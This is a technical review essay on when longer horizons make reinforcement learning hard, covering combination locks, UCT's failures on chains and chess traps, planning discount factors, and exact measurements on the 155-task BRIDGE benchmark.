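Even a tiny penalty can defeat short lookahead when random play rarely succeeds. In a 50-step Deep Sea with treasure in the chest, each move right, towards the treasure, carries a penalty of only 0.0002. Random play finds the treasure so rarely that the treasure's expected value is far smaller than this penalty, so the agent prefers to go left. By direct calculation, the agent must look 44 steps ahead before it prefers to go right. Without the penalty, one step would be enough, but it would take an infeasible number of rollouts.

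Penalties for acting can produce the same effect in ordinary control tasks. Agarwal and colleagues also tested PPO on a version of MountainCar in which a car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the top of a hill and a small penalty for using its engine. PPO learned to keep the car still and continued to do so for the rest of training.

### Where tree search goes wrong

UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), a search method from 2006, is more selective than GORP's search and concentrates its effort on promising actions. It builds a tree of the states it has visited. In each of these states, it takes the action with the highest total of average return plus a bonus, which is larger for actions it has tried less often. Once it leaves the tree, it usually picks random actions until the episode ends. Programs using UCT were the first to reach master level in Go on a 9×9 board.

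Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a simple chain on which UCT does terribly. In a chain with 20 decision points, the agent can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to zero at the last. Continuing all 20 times earns 1, but the reward for stopping falls with each step towards that outcome. Fixed-depth lookahead with random rollouts would need k = 20, because even after 19 correct moves a random final move is worth only 0.5 on average.

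UCT's bonus for an action is √(2 ln p / n), where n is the number of times it has tried the action and p is the number of times it has visited the state. Until UCT finds the final reward of a chain of length D, stopping now always earns a reward at least 1/D higher than anything it has found further along. UCT therefore continues only when the bonus for continuing exceeds 1/D, and to continue n times it must visit the state about $e^{n/2D^2}$ times. This requirement is weak while n is small, but UCT also has to stop about as often as it continues, so the number of visits at least roughly doubles with each step back towards the start of the chain.

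For D = 20, working back toward the start, the number of visits needed reaches about 8,200 well before the first point. The exponential term then dominates. The preceding point needs about 28,000 visits, the one before that about 10¹⁵, and the one before that e raised to a power of more than a trillion, with four points still to go. Coquelin and Munos put the worst case at D − 1 nested exponentials. Exhaustive search is far better than UCT on this task, because trying every sequence of 20 choices would take only about a million attempts, while UCT puts nearly all its effort into branches that only look good.

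That chain is artificial, but chess has natural positions with a similar structure. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a trap as a move after which the opponent can force a win. The trap's level indicates how deep the winning line is. In 200 grandmaster games examined at 47 ply, where a ply is one move by one player, the paper reports traps of level 5 or less in about 12% of the positions. Random play has difficulty detecting a trap because the opponent may have only one winning reply at each turn, and most random continuations miss it.

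UCT detected level-3 traps but usually missed deeper ones. In one position with a level-5 trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and the move it ranked highest at −0.056, although the losing move's true value was −1. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap and let UCT examine ten times as many positions as minimax (the standard exhaustive search for two-player games) needed to find the forced win. For traps at level 5 and above, UCT's estimate was still generally above −0.15. It spent nearly 70% of its time searching deeper than the level-5 win it missed.

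They think this helps explain why UCT was so much better at Go than at chess. Go players win by accumulating territory, so one move rarely ends the game abruptly, whereas checkmate can end a chess game suddenly. A later paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), looked for milder traps, in which the player loses a significant advantage but not necessarily the game. At least one appeared in 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games.

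The later paper also shows how much the results depend on the rollouts. When UCT and minimax both used random rollouts, UCT scored 94% against a four-ply minimax search. In a typical grandmaster position, rollouts between players searching two ply ahead ranked the moves much as an eight-ply search did, while random rollouts did much worse. UCT's weakness in chess therefore comes partly from the random play in its rollouts. DeepMind's AlphaZero later mastered chess with a related tree search that used a trained network's evaluations instead of random rollouts.

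### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, was for several years the best-known practical example of hard exploration. The player has to climb down ladders, cross the room and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key, which earns the first points. One mistake is usually fatal. DeepMind's original DQN agent, which matched or beat a human tester on many Atari games in 2015, scored zero on this one.

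Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, averaged more than 43,000 points. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, using shrunken screen images to decide which ones count as the same. It repeatedly returns to an archived situation and acts at random from there. This preserves partial progress that the score doesn't register, much as the agent in the visible lock remembers the part of the combination it already knows. The first version returned by restoring a saved game state, which requires a simulator. Its exploration phase used no neural network and produced a recorded sequence of actions. A second phase trained a network to reproduce the recorded successes even when the game introduced random disturbances.

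In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, so that game is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use small locks to compare how efficiently algorithms explore, as in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Good methods have existed for decades for problems with few states, all of which the agent can recognise. In a large world, it is harder to decide what counts as new. Osband and colleagues warn that bonuses for rarely visited states work well only if the underlying model treats states as similar in a way that suits the task.

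### A known lock needs no search

Finding the combination of the ten-step lock may take tens of thousands of attempts. Once the agent has found it, it can open the lock by replaying a list of ten actions, which fits into 16 bits, without simulating anything, comparing alternatives or observing the lock.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, use a much longer version to study how errors build up in learned values. It has up to 4,096 states and two actions, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They choose the correct action for each state at random when they create the task and then keep it fixed, so the agent "must memorize all H answer actions", where H is the number of states. With 512 states, the answers take up 64 bytes. Learning them can be difficult, but if a trained network opens the lock, we have no reason to suspect that it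 searches internally.

Randomness in the environment need not make the solution much more complex. In the 2026 lock, even the correct action sometimes sends the agent back to the start. A fixed list of actions would then no longer match the agent's position, so the agent has to observe where it is. A table with one action per position still solves the task.

Reward shaping can also make a task easier to learn without making it easier to perform. In the form Laidlaw and colleagues study, designers add rewards for partial progress without changing the optimal policy. If the agent gets credit for each correct action in the ten-step lock, the lock's effective horizon can fall from more than 9 to about 1. The same sequence of ten actions remains optimal, so acting takes as much computation as before.

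Search at decision time is necessary only if the task changes from one occasion to the next, but that is not enough. If someone changes a lock's combination every day and writes the new one on the door, the agent only has to read it. If they leave no clue, thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent can test a guess only on the lock. Search helps in the remaining case, where the agent has enough information to identify the answer but still has to work it out.

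*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a small example of this remaining case. A language model has to find a three-digit code with no repeated digits. After each digit, it learns whether that digit is in the right place, in the wrong place or absent from the code. There are 720 possible codes, and the model has to find one that fits all the clues. It could go through candidates, which would be a kind of search, or use elimination.

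Working out an answer doesn't always involve search, either. One of the robot tasks in Park and colleagues' experiments is based on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches several neighbouring lights at once. A board of 4 by 6 buttons has 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, possible combinations of presses, and each starting pattern calls for a different one. But a second press of a button undoes the first and the order of presses doesn't matter, so one can solve the puzzle as a set of linear equations without trying out any moves. A network could in principle learn that procedure, or an approximation to it.

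The strongest candidates for internal search are therefore tasks that vary between instances, give enough information to determine a good answer, and have no quick procedure for finding it. Chess traps seem to fit. The losing reply depends on the exact position, so no list of moves covers every game, and nobody knows a simple formula that detects every trap. A trained network may still recognise many traps from familiar patterns, so one has to test the network directly to learn how much it looks ahead.

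This also fits the toy model from Hubinger and colleagues discussed earlier, in which the case for runtime search grows with N, the number of instances that each need a different policy. A fixed lock has N = 1 regardless of its length.

### Are real tasks ever locks?

One could object that combination locks arise only in theory papers, and that real tasks usually give some sign of progress. A half-built wall is visible progress toward a finished one, and a program that passes half its tests is probably better than one that passes none. If so, we can learn little from the worst cases in this literature about the tasks people want AI systems to do.

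There is good evidence for a moderate version of this claim. In the benchmark collection of Laidlaw and colleagues, acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal in 104 of 155 tasks. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues later reported that many environments with random transitions can also be solved with zero or a few steps of value iteration on those values. Most of these tasks clearly do not defeat short lookahead.

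In 51 of the 155 tasks, random play fails to identify the best action in at least one state, and PPO failed to find an optimal policy in 36 of those 51 within five million steps. PPO also failed in 24 of the 104 tasks where one step of lookahead is enough. Random play ranks the actions correctly in those 24, so the likely obstacle is the number of samples needed, as in a combination lock, though PPO can fail for other reasons too. Real tasks may be harder than these results suggest, because the collection consists mostly of games, and game designers generally want players to notice when they are doing well. Researchers also have little reason to keep using a benchmark on which every method scores zero.

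Some practical tasks are locks by design. A password system, for example, gives no credit for getting most of the characters right. Other tasks are lock-like until someone adds intermediate feedback, which is much of what reward shaping does. "Rarely" therefore seems fair for complete locks with no clues, but too strong for tasks that contain a lock-like stretch or an occasional trap. The chess results show that traps can be common even in a game that people have studied for centuries.

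How difficult a lock is also depends on the agent's policy. After the right first action, random play completes the ten-step lock once in 19,683 attempts. An agent that already gets each step right 90% of the time, perhaps because it has practised on similar tasks, completes it from the same point in about 39% of attempts, so a handful of rollouts would be enough to find the right first step.

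## Other theories of how horizon affects difficulty

Researchers have proved that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the horizon, that the number of episodes a learner needs hardly depends on it, and that planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy. These results are consistent because they use "horizon" for different distances and measure different quantities.

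### Planning with a shorter horizon than the task's

A task's discount factor sets how much later rewards are worth, and a planner's discount factor sets how much weight the planner gives them when choosing an action. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) let the two values differ and judged every policy by the task's discount. A planning discount lower than the task's saves computation. It can't improve the policy if the planner has an exact model of the environment, but it can if the planner has to estimate the model from limited data.

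They attribute this to overfitting. With a planning discount of 0, only immediate rewards matter, so (barring ties) only one policy can be optimal. As the discount rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the transitions. When the discount is close to 1, at least $A^{S-2}$ of the $A^S$ policies could be optimal, where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states. The more policies the planner can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

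Their bound shows the trade-off. Write h for the planner's discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), and $h_{\text{task}}$ for the task's. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the planner has n samples for each state and action. Then, with probability 1−δ, the loss from using the planner's policy is at most

$$R_{\max}\left[(h_{\text{task}} - h) + 2h^2 E\right], \qquad E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_h|}{\delta}},$$

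where $|\Pi_h|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards and the second is the cost of errors in the model. If we treat $|\Pi_h|$ as fixed, the sum is smallest at h = 1/(4E), so four times as much data doubles the best planning horizon.

This bound is very loose. For a task with 10 states, two actions and a discount horizon of 100, it favours a planning horizon of 25 only after about 68,000 samples per state-action pair. Even then, it allows a loss of 87.5 out of a possible 100.

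The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, two actions and a discount of 0.99. With 5 to 50 short runs of random experience, the best planning discount averaged less than 0.65, which is a discount horizon of under three steps in tasks with a horizon of 100. The best discount rose with more data. They found the same pattern with UCT, the tree search described earlier, on a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. UCT had an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulated runs. It did best at an intermediate depth of less than 20 steps, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

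Random tasks probably favour short horizons, though. Each action in them leads to one of five states chosen at random, so its effects fade quickly. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) showed that when the model is accurate, a short horizon causes little loss if actions barely affect which state comes next, or if all states are about equally valuable.

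Later work supports the basic idea. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number of possible policies grows gradually with the discount, so adjusting the discount gives fairly fine control over overfitting. In *POMRL* (2022), planners with better prior knowledge of the environment could use longer horizons. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error accumulates around that state.

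### The Blackwell discount factor

Even with a perfect model, raising the planning discount stops helping beyond a certain point. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) calls this point the Blackwell discount factor. Any policy that is optimal for a discount above it remains optimal as the discount approaches 1. The Blackwell discount factor is always below 1 in a task with finitely many states and actions.

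In the earlier task with a deceptive reward, the agent can accept 0.1 at once or make six correct decisions to earn 1. The larger reward comes five steps later, so a planner prefers it if $\gamma^5 > 0.1$, which means γ above about 0.63 and a discount horizon of only 2.7 steps. But a planner with this discount still has to work through all six decisions to find the larger reward. The discount affects only the weight of that reward once the planner has found it.

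*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) describes this concept as closely resembling the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues, but the resemblance is weak. In the ten-step combination lock, any discount factor above 0 makes the one rewarding sequence optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0 and the discount horizon is 1. The lock's effective horizon is about 9.4 because the rewarding sequence is hard to find.

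Lefebvre and Durand's main finding concerns agents that can't see everything. In randomly generated ten-state tasks where some states looked identical to the agent, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower when the agent could tell fewer states apart. They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise none worked.

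In the worst case, the Blackwell discount factor can be extremely close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) review examples with random transitions in which the discount horizon is of order $2^{n/3}$ for n states. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) point out in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* that the computation needed to find an optimal policy grows with the discount horizon. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea of a Blackwell discount factor to language models and shows that, for any finite set of reasoning problems, a single discount below 1 is high enough for all of them. It doesn't show how close to 1 that discount has to be.

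### How far learned world models can plan

A world model predicts what will happen after a given action. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested five world models on simulated robot tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 control steps. Each model predicted five steps ahead and scored a sequence of actions by how close the predicted state came to a target state. The models ranked the expert's next actions above at least 90% of random alternatives only when the target was at most five to ten steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range.

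In the experiments of Alrasheed and colleagues, more distant targets are harder to reach mainly because the score is based on distance. A robot may first have to move its gripper away from the target position to grasp an object, and the score penalises this, much as a deceptive reward would. Model error, the natural explanation given the results of Jiang and colleagues, matters less. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead.

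With replanning after every step, lengthening the model's rollouts from five steps to thirty raised the success rate from 30% to 52%, despite the model's errors. The longer rollouts took six times as much computation, but they still reached 47% when computation was held equal. Five-step planning did better still, succeeding in 76% of episodes, when the planner was given a target five steps ahead from an expert's run. Such targets are not normally available, and finding them without an expert is still an open problem.

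### Planning cost with a simulator

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) counts the computation needed for each decision. It assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. From the current state, the planner samples each action C times, does the same from every resulting state, and continues to depth D. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero. Then it works back up the tree, averaging over the C outcomes of each action and choosing the best action in each state. With A actions, each decision takes about $(AC)^D$ simulator calls.

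The number of states does not appear in this formula. C can be modest even if an action has a million possible outcomes, because the planner needs only their average value, not the probability of each. The required depth, however, depends on the discount. Neglecting at most 1% of the greatest possible return requires a D of 7 for a discount of 0.5 and 459 for 0.99. With two actions and no randomness, the tree has 128 leaves at depth 7 and about $10^{138}$ at depth 459.

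Kearns and colleagues prove that a planner with only a simulator cannot, in general, avoid computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their proof uses a binary tree with one reward at a random leaf, which makes the task a combination lock. Particular tasks can take much less computation. If the planner merges identical states at the same depth, a four-cell corridor with D = 50 gives a tree of about 200 nodes instead of one with $2^{50}$ leaves. The planner can also replace the zero values at the bottom of the tree with estimates of later reward, as GORP does with random rollouts.

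### Long episodes can need few extra samples

The horizon can matter very little if we measure difficulty by the experience a learner needs instead of the computation. In *Open Problem*, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) asked whether a learner necessarily needs more episodes when the episodes are longer. To make the comparison fair, they assumed that the total reward in an episode can't exceed 1, whatever its length. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to T, and the guarantees for all algorithms known at the time grew at least that fast.

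Wang, Du and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020). Their algorithm lists enough policies to include a nearly optimal one for any task with S states and A actions. It records what happened after each action in each state and uses these records to simulate the other policies on the list. It runs new episodes only when simulations run out of records too often. The list is extremely long, but the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of its length.

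With S states and A actions, the algorithm needs at most about $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes to come within ε of the best return, ignoring logarithmic factors. With those factors included, lengthening the episodes from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the bound by less than eight. Even without them, the bound is 1.6 billion episodes for 10 states, two actions and ε = 0.1. In 2021, Zhang, Ji and Du found a more efficient algorithm, with a bound whose main term is about $SA/\varepsilon^2$, close to the known minimum.

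These bounds count episodes, so the total number of steps still grows with T. They also assume a fixed set of states and a learner that explores deliberately. PPO and DQN explore mostly at random, so the bounds don't explain their success. A long task can still be hard under these bounds, because S can grow with T, as it does in combination locks.

### When the agent ignores later rewards

The effective planning window, W, is the number of steps an agent must look ahead to choose optimally while ignoring all later reward. In deterministic tasks, it gives a bound of $T^2A^W$ steps of experience, the same form as GORP's $T^2A^H$. Laidlaw and colleagues compare W with H on the earlier dense-reward task. W is 1 when each correct action earns its reward immediately. Moving all the rewards to the end of the episode raises W to T, which makes the bound no better than the worst case, but leaves H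 unchanged.

In the six-decision task with the deceptive reward, W is 6, while three steps of lookahead are enough with random rollouts. But random rollouts can also do worse than ignoring the future. Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches of an 11-step episode. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, then 1 for each correct choice between two actions until a mistake ends all reward. The second gives nothing immediately, then 0.5 per step whatever the agent does. The first branch can yield 11 in total and the second only 5, so an agent that considers only immediate reward chooses correctly throughout. Under random play, however, the first branch yields about 2 on average, so random rollouts favour the second unless the agent looks at least five steps ahead.

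### Lookahead as a Newton step

None of this explains why improving a policy as poor as random play just once so often produces a much better one. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an explanation by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, who treats one-step lookahead as a step of Newton's method. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess, then solving the simpler equation to get the next guess. Here the equation is the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and expected next-state value that any action gives.

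Consider a game with one state and two actions. "Cash in" pays 2 and ends the game half the time. "Keep going" pays 1 and ends it one time in ten. The value V of the game satisfies

$$V = \max(2 + 0.5V,\; 1 + 0.9V).$$

The right-hand side consists of two straight lines that meet at V = 2.5. Always cashing in is worth 4, always keeping going is worth 10, and random play is worth 5. Starting from V = 5, one-step lookahead gives 4.5 for cashing in and 5.5 for keeping going, so the improved policy is to always keep going. That policy is optimal, so random play needs only one improvement. In terms of Newton's method, keeping going is the higher line at the guess of 5, and solving its equation, V = 1 + 0.9V, gives the exact answer of 10. Value iteration from the same guess gives 5.5, then 5.95, and takes 44 sweeps to get within 0.05 of 10.

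The random policy's value was only half the correct value, but the agent still chose correctly because it was above 2.5. If the value had been 2, the agent would have cashed in. One sweep of value iteration would have raised it to 3, and lookahead would then have chosen correctly. A few steps of value iteration can therefore help when the random policy's values alone mislead the agent. This account assumes exact values, however, and in a combination lock the agent would need far too many rollouts to estimate them.

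### Why these theories don't settle the question of search

In all of these theories, episode length alone does not determine difficulty. Most of them also suggest that an agent doesn't need to look as far ahead if it has good information about what comes afterwards, such as a nearby target, a value estimate at the bottom of a search tree or a good starting guess for Newton's method.

But these theories all describe the work of finding good actions from data or a simulator, and a trained network has already done much of that work. The sparse-sampling result is the most relevant to internal search because it counts the computation for each decision. But its lower bound applies to a planner that starts with only a simulator, not to a network that has already learned the path to the hidden reward.

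Alrasheed and colleagues also tested a robot policy called π0, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. After fine-tuning, it succeeded in 65% of episodes on the same sixteen tasks without a separate planner. Success rose to 77% with nearby targets to aim for and a world model to choose among eight of π0's proposals. We can't tell from these success rates whether π0's network compares possible futures internally.

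## Exact measurements on 155 benchmark environments

Testing these theories against each other requires realistic tasks for which the lookahead depth, the gap and the other quantities can be calculated exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues built a collection of 155 such tasks, all deterministic, called BRIDGE. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (16 games with randomly generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid mazes with obstacles such as locked doors and lava). Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and the agent has 3 to 18 actions. The smallest task has 21 states and the largest has about 35 million. The public data release, *BRIDGE* (2023), includes a complete table of each task.

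### Listing every state

A program started from the first state of each task, tried every action, recorded the reward and the next state, and repeated this from each new state until none were left. It then merged states that had the same screen, gave the same rewards and led to the same next states. In Pong, the program tried more than 20,000 actions per second on 64 processor cores.

One saved Atari state takes up 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million would fill more than a terabyte without compression. Laidlaw and colleagues left out any version of a game with more than 100 million states, which is why the episodes are so short. In almost all the Atari tasks, each action lasts half a second, so a ten-step task covers five seconds of play.

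With a complete table, a program can calculate every Q-value exactly by working backwards from the last step. The table also gives the best possible return, which is needed to tell whether a learner has found an optimal policy. Sampling could not have replaced these tables. BRIDGE includes about six seconds of Montezuma's Revenge, in which random play almost never scores, and according to the paper's bound, finding the best action there could take about a billion rollouts per action.

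### How often random play ranks the actions correctly

For each task, Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether it is optimal to always take an action with the highest Q-value under the random policy. They also trained PPO for five million steps with each of two settings, and counted it as successful only if, with the better setting, it found an optimal policy in at least three of five runs.

| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's Q-values? | PPO succeeds | PPO fails | Total |
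|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| No | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks in the first row and 29% of those in the second. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect about 64 tasks in the top left cell instead of 80.

A random policy's action values can rank actions correctly even when the policy itself scores poorly. In the 70-step version of Freeway, random play scores 0.23 points on average, while the best possible score is 9. An agent that always took the action with the highest value under the random policy would score 9.

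The 33 MiniGrid tasks among the 104 were certain in advance to have the property, though, because they give a reward only for reaching a goal and the proof described earlier covers all such tasks. The property holds in 42 of the 55 Procgen tasks but only 29 of the 67 Atari tasks. It is still linked to PPO's success when MiniGrid is excluded. PPO solves 54 of the 71 remaining tasks that have the property and 15 of the 51 that don't.

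### The exceptions

The 24 tasks where random play ranks the actions correctly but PPO fails are 14 Procgen levels, seven MiniGrid mazes and three Atari tasks. Most resemble combination locks. In 19 of the 24, the effective horizon gives a bound of more than 100 million steps of experience, at least 20 times what PPO had.

The other five are the Atari games Alien and Chopper Command, one level each of the Procgen games BigFish and Chaser, and a MiniGrid maze with four rooms. Their bounds are all below 100 million steps, and DQN solved all five. The paper's list of final returns shows PPO at the optimum in each, so PPO may have only narrowly failed to meet a strict definition of success.

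PPO succeeded on 15 tasks where random play misranks some actions, and it needed at most 600,000 steps on each. Eleven of the tasks are from Atari, including Pong at 30 and 40 steps, and four are from Procgen. In at least 14 of them, two to seven steps of lookahead are enough to correct the random policy's mistakes. PPO can also improve its policy more than once. After the first improvement, it collects experience with the better policy, whose values may rank the remaining actions correctly.

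### How much lookahead the tasks need

The same tables give the smallest k for which each task is k-QVI-solvable. The counts below combine these values with each task's results for PPO and DQN, which Laidlaw and colleagues also trained for five million steps.

| Smallest k | Atari | Procgen | MiniGrid | All tasks | PPO solves | DQN solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 42 | 33 | 104 | 80 | 85 |
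| 2 to 10 | 26 | 10 | 0 | 36 | 15 | 28 |
| 11 or more | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |

PPO's success rate drops from 77% to 42% and then to zero. DQN's hardly changes between the first two rows (82% and 78%) and drops only when k is above 10. Laidlaw and colleagues write that in these environments modern algorithms seem to do "not much more than acting greedily on the random policy Q-values". That describes PPO reasonably well, but DQN clearly does more, since it solves 32 of the 51 tasks where acting greedily on random-policy values fails.

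DQN solved two levels of the Procgen game FruitBot in far fewer steps than their effective horizons imply. The levels last 40 steps and need k = 13 and k = 18, and their effective horizons imply bounds of about 10²¹ and 10²⁶ steps. DQN took 144,000 and 361,000. The levels have only 230 and 379 states, but GORP treats every sequence of actions separately, even when many of them lead to the same state. DQN learns the value of a state regardless of how it got there, so it can probably pass values back from the rewards without trying long sequences. The bounds for R-MAX, which explores deliberately, are 83,000 and 136,000 steps, much closer to what DQN needed.

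The depth also depends on episode length. In Pong, k is 1 for 20 steps, 6 for 30 and 40 steps, 13 for 50, 20 for 70 and 42 for 100. In Breakout, it rises from 1 at 10 steps to 105 at 200. One step of lookahead is enough in 23 of the 41 Atari tasks that last up to 20 steps and in six of the 26 longer ones. The finding that two-thirds of the tasks need only one step may therefore not hold for full-length games.

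Extrapolating the rise in k too confidently would be a mistake, however. Optimal play requires every decision to be right, and a longer episode has more decisions where random play can be misleading. The rise is also uneven. Freeway needs k = 39 for 100 steps but only k = 3 for 200. The arbitrary cutoff is a likely reason, because it may leave just enough time for one last point if the player wastes no steps. PPO scored 12 of 13 possible points in the 100-step version and 24 of 25 in the 200-step version, and both count as failures. A large k can therefore mean that the last point is hard to get, even if playing well is easy.

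### Predicting how long learning takes

Because the effective horizon also counts rollouts, it should predict learning better than k alone. Laidlaw and colleagues compared its bound, $T^2A^H$, with four others. Earlier sections covered three of them: the worst case, the effective planning window, which ignores all reward beyond the window, and the R-MAX bound of S × A × T. The fourth, the covering length, is the number of episodes of random play needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state.

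They used four measures:

- The rank correlation is 1 if a bound puts the tasks in the same order of difficulty as the learner's results, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
- The median error is the factor by which the bound typically misses the number of steps the learner needed, in either direction.
- AUROC is the chance that a bound is lower for a randomly chosen task that the learner solved than for one that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5.
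- Accuracy is the share of tasks for which the bound correctly predicts success or failure, using the cutoff that works best on these same tasks.

The first two measures cover only the tasks that the learner solved. Each cell gives the result for PPO and then for DQN.

| Bound | Rank correlation | Median error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
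| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 × 10⁶ / 3.9 × 10⁶ | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.85 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵ / 8.0 × 10⁴ | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| R-MAX | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
| Effective horizon | **0.81 / 0.74** | 31 / 67 | **0.92 / 0.92** | **0.86 / 0.86** |

The effective horizon is the best predictor of how the tasks rank by the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. It predicts each algorithm's ranking about as well as the other algorithm's results do, since the rank correlation between the two algorithms' step counts is 0.77. The planning window is second best at ranking the tasks, but its absolute predictions are off by a factor of about 100,000 because it leaves out what happens after the lookahead.

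The R-MAX bound has a smaller median error than the effective horizon but ranks the tasks badly. In an easy level of the Procgen game Jumper, random play already earns half of the maximum reward on average, and PPO found an optimal policy in 224 steps. The level has 120,000 states, so the R-MAX bound is 22 million steps. For a MiniGrid maze with four rooms in a row, which has 5,700 states, the bound is only 3.4 million steps, yet neither PPO nor DQN solved it. The effective horizon gives 3,600 steps for the first task and about 10¹⁷ for the second, which ranks them correctly. The R-MAX bound doesn't depend on where the rewards are or how likely random play is to find them, and both strongly affect learners that explore mostly at random.

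A small median error also doesn't show that a bound predicts which tasks are harder. Guessing 100,000 steps for every task would be within a factor of four of the right answer for more than half of the tasks PPO solved, and would estimate the absolute number of steps more accurately than every bound in the table.

The accuracy figures need a similar comparison. Always predicting success would give an accuracy of 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for DQN, because they solve 61% and 75% of the tasks. For PPO, predicting success when k = 1 and failure otherwise gives 0.75, and using the effective horizon gives 0.86. For DQN, the effective horizon also gives 0.86, which is barely better than the 0.85 of two rival predictors.

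### Changing only the reward

Tasks differ in many ways, so a correlation across them can't show that the effective horizon makes a task hard. Reward shaping gives a more direct test because it changes the reward but not the maze. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped variants of the 33 MiniGrid tasks. Depending on the variant, the agent earned extra reward for moving closer to the goal, opening doors, picking up objects, or both doors and objects. They compared the predicted change in the number of steps needed with the actual change.

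| Bound | PPO: correlation | DQN: correlation | PPO: median error | DQN: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 12 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

These correlations are much weaker than those across tasks, and for DQN the planning window predicts the effect of shaping considerably better than the effective horizon does. Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping seems too strong.

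In the last row, the other three bounds always predict no change because they don't depend on the reward. Their median error is therefore the size of the typical change, a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. The effective horizon gives some indication of which variants will help more, but its estimate of the size of the effect is usually less accurate than assuming no effect.

The test may also have missed the largest effects, because it includes only pairs in which the learner solved both the original task and the shaped variant. PPO and DQN each failed on seven of the original mazes, so every variant of those mazes was excluded. If shaping let a learner solve a maze it had failed on, the correlations omit that success. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested starting PPO from pre-trained policies, which changes the rollout policy instead of the reward.

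### What the design cannot show

BRIDGE is most informative about short tasks whose number of states doesn't grow too quickly. Of the 155 tasks, 62 last only ten steps. Some Atari games are missing because even ten steps produced too many states. The longer Atari tasks come from the few games where the number of states remained manageable, and four games (Atlantis, Breakout, Freeway and Pong) account for 28 of the 67 Atari tasks. Versions of the same game are hardly independent evidence, so the collection provides less evidence about games in general than 155 independent tasks would.

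Laidlaw and colleagues also chose popular benchmarks, which tend to be ones where learners make progress. The two-thirds figure describes these benchmarks, and there is no good way to extend it to tasks such as writing software or running a business.

The tasks are deterministic and always start in the same state, so an agent never has to handle a new situation after training. Procgen generates its levels at random to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen, but BRIDGE treats each level as a separate task. The bounds also don't account for what the agent observes. PPO and DQN learned the Atari and Procgen tasks from images, and a different representation of the same states could make a task easier or harder to learn.

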